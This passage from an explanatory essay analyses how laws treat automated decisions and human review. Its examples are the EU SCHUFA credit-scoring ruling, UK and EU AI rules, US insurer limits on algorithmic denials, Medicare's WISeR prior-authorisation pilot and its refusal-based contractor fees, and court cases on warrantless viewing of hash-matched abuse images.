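The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay. That calculation was solely automated because no person took part in it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant. The Court of Justice therefore held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision whenever a lender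 "draws strongly" on its score.

The Court also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Credit scoring remained legal, but only under one of the three exceptions. The Court doubted that German law provided one but left the question to the German court. More awkwardly, an agency's duties now depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score could be a decision at one bank and background information at another, and the agency may not know which.

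### When a score only orders a queue

Suppose the bank in the running example uses its classifier only to rank 2,930 payments for review, and lets them all go through in the meantime. Reviewers clear 1,980 of them, so two thirds of the flagged customers face no penalty, and the bank can hardly be drawing strongly on the score when it decides whom to penalise. The score determines only whose payments are reviewed first, which is unlikely to be a significant effect, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

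If the bank changed its practice so that reviewers confirmed nearly every mark within seconds, the SCHUFA reasoning would cover the score even though a person signed each decision. The same reasoning might also apply if the bank froze each account until a reviewer reached it, because the score alone could then leave a customer without money for a week.

A review queue can also decide cases that no one reviews. For example, if a housing fund ranks 1,000 applications by score and its staff can read only the top 800 before the money runs out, the other 200 applicants get nothing because of their scores, even though no one refused them.

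The Court set no percentage for how often outcomes must match scores. An organisation assessing its position under the ruling would learn more by testing its reviewers with deliberately wrong outputs than by counting how often they agree with the score.

Article 22 does little for people harmed by a miss. A customer whose stolen money was in one of the 97,070 payments the filter cleared could argue that clearing it was an automated decision about them. But the article was written with refused applicants in mind, and the bank would reply that it had made no decision about the customer.

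### Changes in Europe and Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. At present, a court could find a lender's software unnecessary because a loan officer could have read the application. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve the change. It would leave the SCHUFA reading of "decision" largely intact.

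Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. The new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now let software make most significant decisions, provided they tell the person affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

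The British law treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A doctor's sign-off on a denial in 1.2 seconds, as reportedly happened at Cigna, would surely not count as meaningful. But for most decisions, the Act moves the human check from before the decision to after it, and requires it only if the person asks. The low appeal rates among Medicare Advantage patients and the people accused in Michigan suggest that many people won't ask.

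The EU's Digital Services Act makes a similar compromise for online platforms. Software may remove a post by itself, but the platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". People can also complain if they reported a post and the platform left it up, so the rule covers reported misses as well as false alarms. The smallest companies are exempt. A platform that let software reject appeals with nobody supervising would break this rule. It is less clear whether one employee could lawfully supervise a system that drafts thousands of rulings a day.

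Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for public benefits. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it, but they don't have to decide every case. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

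Under the AI Act, a tool that only prepares a case for human assessment can be exempt from the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people. A score that orders a queue of benefit claimants could therefore be high-risk under the AI Act even if Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to it. The bank's classifier would probably not be high-risk, because the Act's credit-scoring category excludes software that detects financial fraud.

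None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Software may approve, but a clinician must refuse

American health insurance law increasingly lets software approve a treatment but requires a clinician's involvement to refuse one. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists several states with such rules. Maryland and Nebraska forbid insurers to deny, delay or modify care based solely on an algorithm. Arizona requires medical directors to exercise independent judgement on each denial. In March 2026, Indiana passed a bill that stops insurers from automatically reclassifying a claim to a cheaper category on grounds of medical necessity unless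 a person has reviewed the patient's record.

The reasoning depends on whom each error harms. If software wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer pays for care its rules don't cover, but if it wrongly refuses one, the insurer saves money and the patient pays for the treatment or goes without. An insurer that counted only its own losses would set λ, the relative cost of a wrongful refusal, far too low. The insurer also has the bills, data and staff to find wrongful approvals and adjust the software, while a patient who is wrongly refused can only ask again.

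Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 850 meet its criteria. Software immediately approves 700, five of them by mistake. Of the remaining 300, 155 meet the criteria. If the software refused all 300, 155 patients would wrongly lose their treatment. A clinician who is right 90% of the time would wrongly refuse about 16 and wrongly approve about 15. The insurer would pay for 300 reviews and some unnecessary treatment, and about 140 patients would get care they would otherwise have lost.

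A wrongful approval can hurt the patient as well as the insurer, because an unnecessary procedure can cause pain, bleeding or infection. But the patient's doctor has at least examined them and recommended the treatment.

The one-sided rule has two weaknesses. The clinician sees only requests that the software declined to approve, which may lead the clinician to expect a refusal. The rule also sets no limit on how many requests the software passes on or how long they wait. It does not protect a patient whose request waits for two months, because the request has not been denied.

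### Medicare's pilot in six states

The largest public test of this arrangement began in January 2026. Unlike the private Medicare Advantage plans, traditional Medicare had rarely required approval before treatment. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington must now either request approval for certain procedures or have the claim checked before Medicare pays. The procedures include steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. A different technology company reviews the requests in each state. About 6.4 million people live under the scheme, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). But KFF estimates that it will affect about 207,500 people in the first year, a figure cited in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in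 Six States*.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, applies the one-sided rule. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that refusals "cannot be performed solely by technology" and that the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington State, puts it more bluntly in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, saying that under the scheme's guidelines AI "can only affirm or approve requests".

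### Approvals in Texas and refusals in Washington

The best-known figures come from Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first.

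The percentages don't show whether the first figure reflects the software alone. If it does, it is a good argument for the one-sided rule, because automatic refusal would have been wrong, in the physicians' judgement, for 22 of 38 patients (58%). But CMS requires a clinician to confirm every refusal, so a clinician may already have signed the 38 initial refusals, and a second physician may have reversed 22 of them after a discussion or with better paperwork. In that case the figures don't measure the software's errors, and suggest that the first clinicians reviewed the requests poorly or that the original requests were incomplete.

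According to Crowell & Moring, EFF's lawsuit contrasts the Texas rate with an approval rate of about 92% in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is unfair because WISeR covers only services that CMS selected as ones it thought doctors were overusing. If CMS chose well, one would expect a lower approval rate.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records on the scheme. The records it obtained show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, compared with a final refusal rate of about 16% in Texas. The two states may differ in their mix of procedures and local coverage rules, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation. Virtix attributes most of its refusals to documents that don't yet show the patient meets Medicare's criteria. If so, many of the refusals had more to do with paperwork than with whether the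 patient needed treatment.

Even the number of refusals is disputed. EFF counts more than 20,000 by two contractors in three months, while Terzo, citing the same release, gives 5,944 for two contractors. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for each state's approval, refusal and appeal figures. When Think Global Health questioned the Texas contractor for *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, the company referred the questions to CMS.

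None of this measures how accurate the software is. EFF had asked for any tests of accuracy or bias. The inventory on EFF's case page lists contracts, status reports, complaints and a guide to CMS's audits, but no test results.

### Paid for refusals

The payment terms are much better documented. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor can earn a fee for each refusal that stands. The fee is a share of what Medicare would typically have spent on the treatment, adjusted for the contractor's accuracy and speed. According to Terzo, the share can be up to 20%. By contrast, Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, whatever they decide, according to *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

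CMS has several safeguards against unjustified refusals. A contractor loses the fee if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, at the contractor's expense, and the contractor can earn only one fee per patient for a given treatment. CMS also audits decisions and can end a contract.

The adjustment for quality is weak, however. According to records obtained by EFF, the penalty for low scores is only 5% to 10% of the payment. Suppose a contractor earns $200 for each refusal that stands. With 100 correct refusals and a good score, it earns $20,000. If it also refuses 30 valid requests and none of those refusals are reversed, it still earns $23,400 after a 10% penalty. The penalty outweighs the gain only if there are fewer than about 11 unreversed wrongful refusals for every 100 correct ones. This calculation leaves out the cost of clinicians' time and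 the risk of losing the contract, and it is not evidence that any contractor behaves this way. But with such a small penalty, CMS relies heavily on patients and doctors to get mistakes reversed.

Another reason appeals are a poor safeguard here is that patients can appeal only a denied claim, and there is no claim unless the doctor goes ahead with the treatment. Someone who can't risk the bill can only ask the doctor to resubmit the request. If the patient gives up, the refusal stands and the contractor keeps its fee.

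The technology company's role also resembles SCHUFA's. One of Medicare's ordinary contractors formally denies the claim, but it bases the denial on the technology company's finding. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), the audit office concluded that the scheme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. Unlike at SCHUFA, a clinician at the company is supposed to have reviewed each refusal, but nothing published so far shows how long those reviews take or how often the clinicians disagree with the software.

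### Delays that nobody decided on

The strongest evidence in the records concerns backlogs. Hanson describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March:

| Contractor | State | CMS's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
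| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal not working after an extended deadline |

Contractors were supposed to answer within three days. Only the complaint about Virtix's denial patterns concerns the decisions themselves, and it doesn't specify whether software or clinicians caused those patterns. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed schedule and said its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews.

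The delays in Ohio may have had little to do with AI judgement. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. That is the natural fallback under a one-sided rule, because mistaken approvals cost Medicare money but do not deny patients care. Yet in March an Ohio provider complained of waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that a claim needs, according to records EFF published. If Innovaccer carried out its plan, patients waited for weeks even though the system was approving every request.

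OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that in Washington, Virtix's website let only the employee who had submitted a request follow up on it, so a request could stall when that employee was ill. Virtix told the Seattle Times, in a report carried by The Spokesman-Review, that an unexpectedly large number of requests had caused its early delays.

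Virtix Health reports that its average response time fell from almost nine days to about half a day by the eleventh week. But OPB reported at the end of May that approvals at four Seattle-area hospitals were taking 15 to 20 days, up from one to three. Both could be accurate, because Virtix stops counting when it issues its decision, and a Medicare contractor then takes two or three more days to assign a tracking number. Virtix also restarts its count when a refused request comes back with more documents, even though the patient has been waiting since the first request. About six months into the pilot, CMS ordered Virtix to take corrective action, according to Health Care Un-Covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

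### Treatments that nobody refused

Some patients have lost care without being refused it. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who used to drive two and a half hours each quarter for a spinal injection. This year he made the trip twice to get one injection, a total of ten hours of driving. His clinic then wanted him to come back to fill in a form about his pain, and he hasn't gone.

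Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota compared health records in the six states with those in the rest of the country. In the pilot's first six months, patients received 15% fewer of the steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to the Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months.

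That drop combines refusals, requests still waiting and treatments that doctors stopped requesting. A law about who may sign a refusal affects only the refusals. The drop might be a success if the missing treatments were useless, and CMS chose the treatments on its list because it thought many of them were. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says that whether the missing treatments were useless is "the key question we can’t yet answer".

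CMS also plans to exempt doctors who win approval at least 90% of the time, according to PYMNTS. That would shorten the queue and spare reliable doctors the paperwork. But it would close their cases without review, so CMS would need to sample them to check whether the doctors remained reliable.

The pilot was still running in late 2026. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. Hanson reports that the law funding the government expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to stop the pilot.

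### Illegal images that no employee opened

In American criminal cases, whether the police acted lawfully can depend on whether a person has looked at a file that software flagged. Email and storage companies scan users' files for known images of child sexual abuse. The software reduces each file to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that someone has identified as illegal. Federal law doesn't require companies to scan, but it does require them to report apparent abuse images to a national clearing house, which passes the reports to the police.

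The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not searches that private companies make on their own initiative. If a company employee opens a file and reports it, the police may look at the same file without a warrant because they are only repeating the employee's search. Courts have disagreed about whether the police need a warrant when software matched the file to a known one and no employee opened it.

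In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court allowed a detective to open two files that Google's software had matched. The defendant had not challenged the reliability of hash matching, and the court considered a match virtually certain to be the same image that a Google employee had already viewed. The detective therefore learned nothing new by opening the files. Another appeals court had reasoned similarly in *United States v. Reddick* (2018).

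*United States v. Wilson* (2021) reached the opposite result. Google had reported four email attachments that none of its employees had opened, and an agent viewed them without a warrant. The court ruled that the agent's search went further than Google's because the agent learned what the images showed, while Google had supplied little more than a category label. A Google employee had once looked at a matching image, but it was someone else's copy.

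In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the court agreed with *Wilson* that the police needed a warrant, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. The court also suggested that a match could well be strong enough to obtain the warrant.

The judges in *Miller* were right that a hash match is far more reliable than most classifier outputs, but a match establishes only that two files are the same. The judgment that the image is illegal comes from the person who labelled the first copy, and any mistake that person made would recur with every match. The argument in *Miller* would be much harder to make for a classifier that flags new abuse images, since no employee would have seen any copy of the file.

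A company could avoid the problem by having staff open every match before reporting it, but more people would then have to look at images of abuse. Asking a judge for a warrant seems the better way to add a human check. The match is then a reason to look, and someone who works for neither the company nor the police decides whether to allow it.
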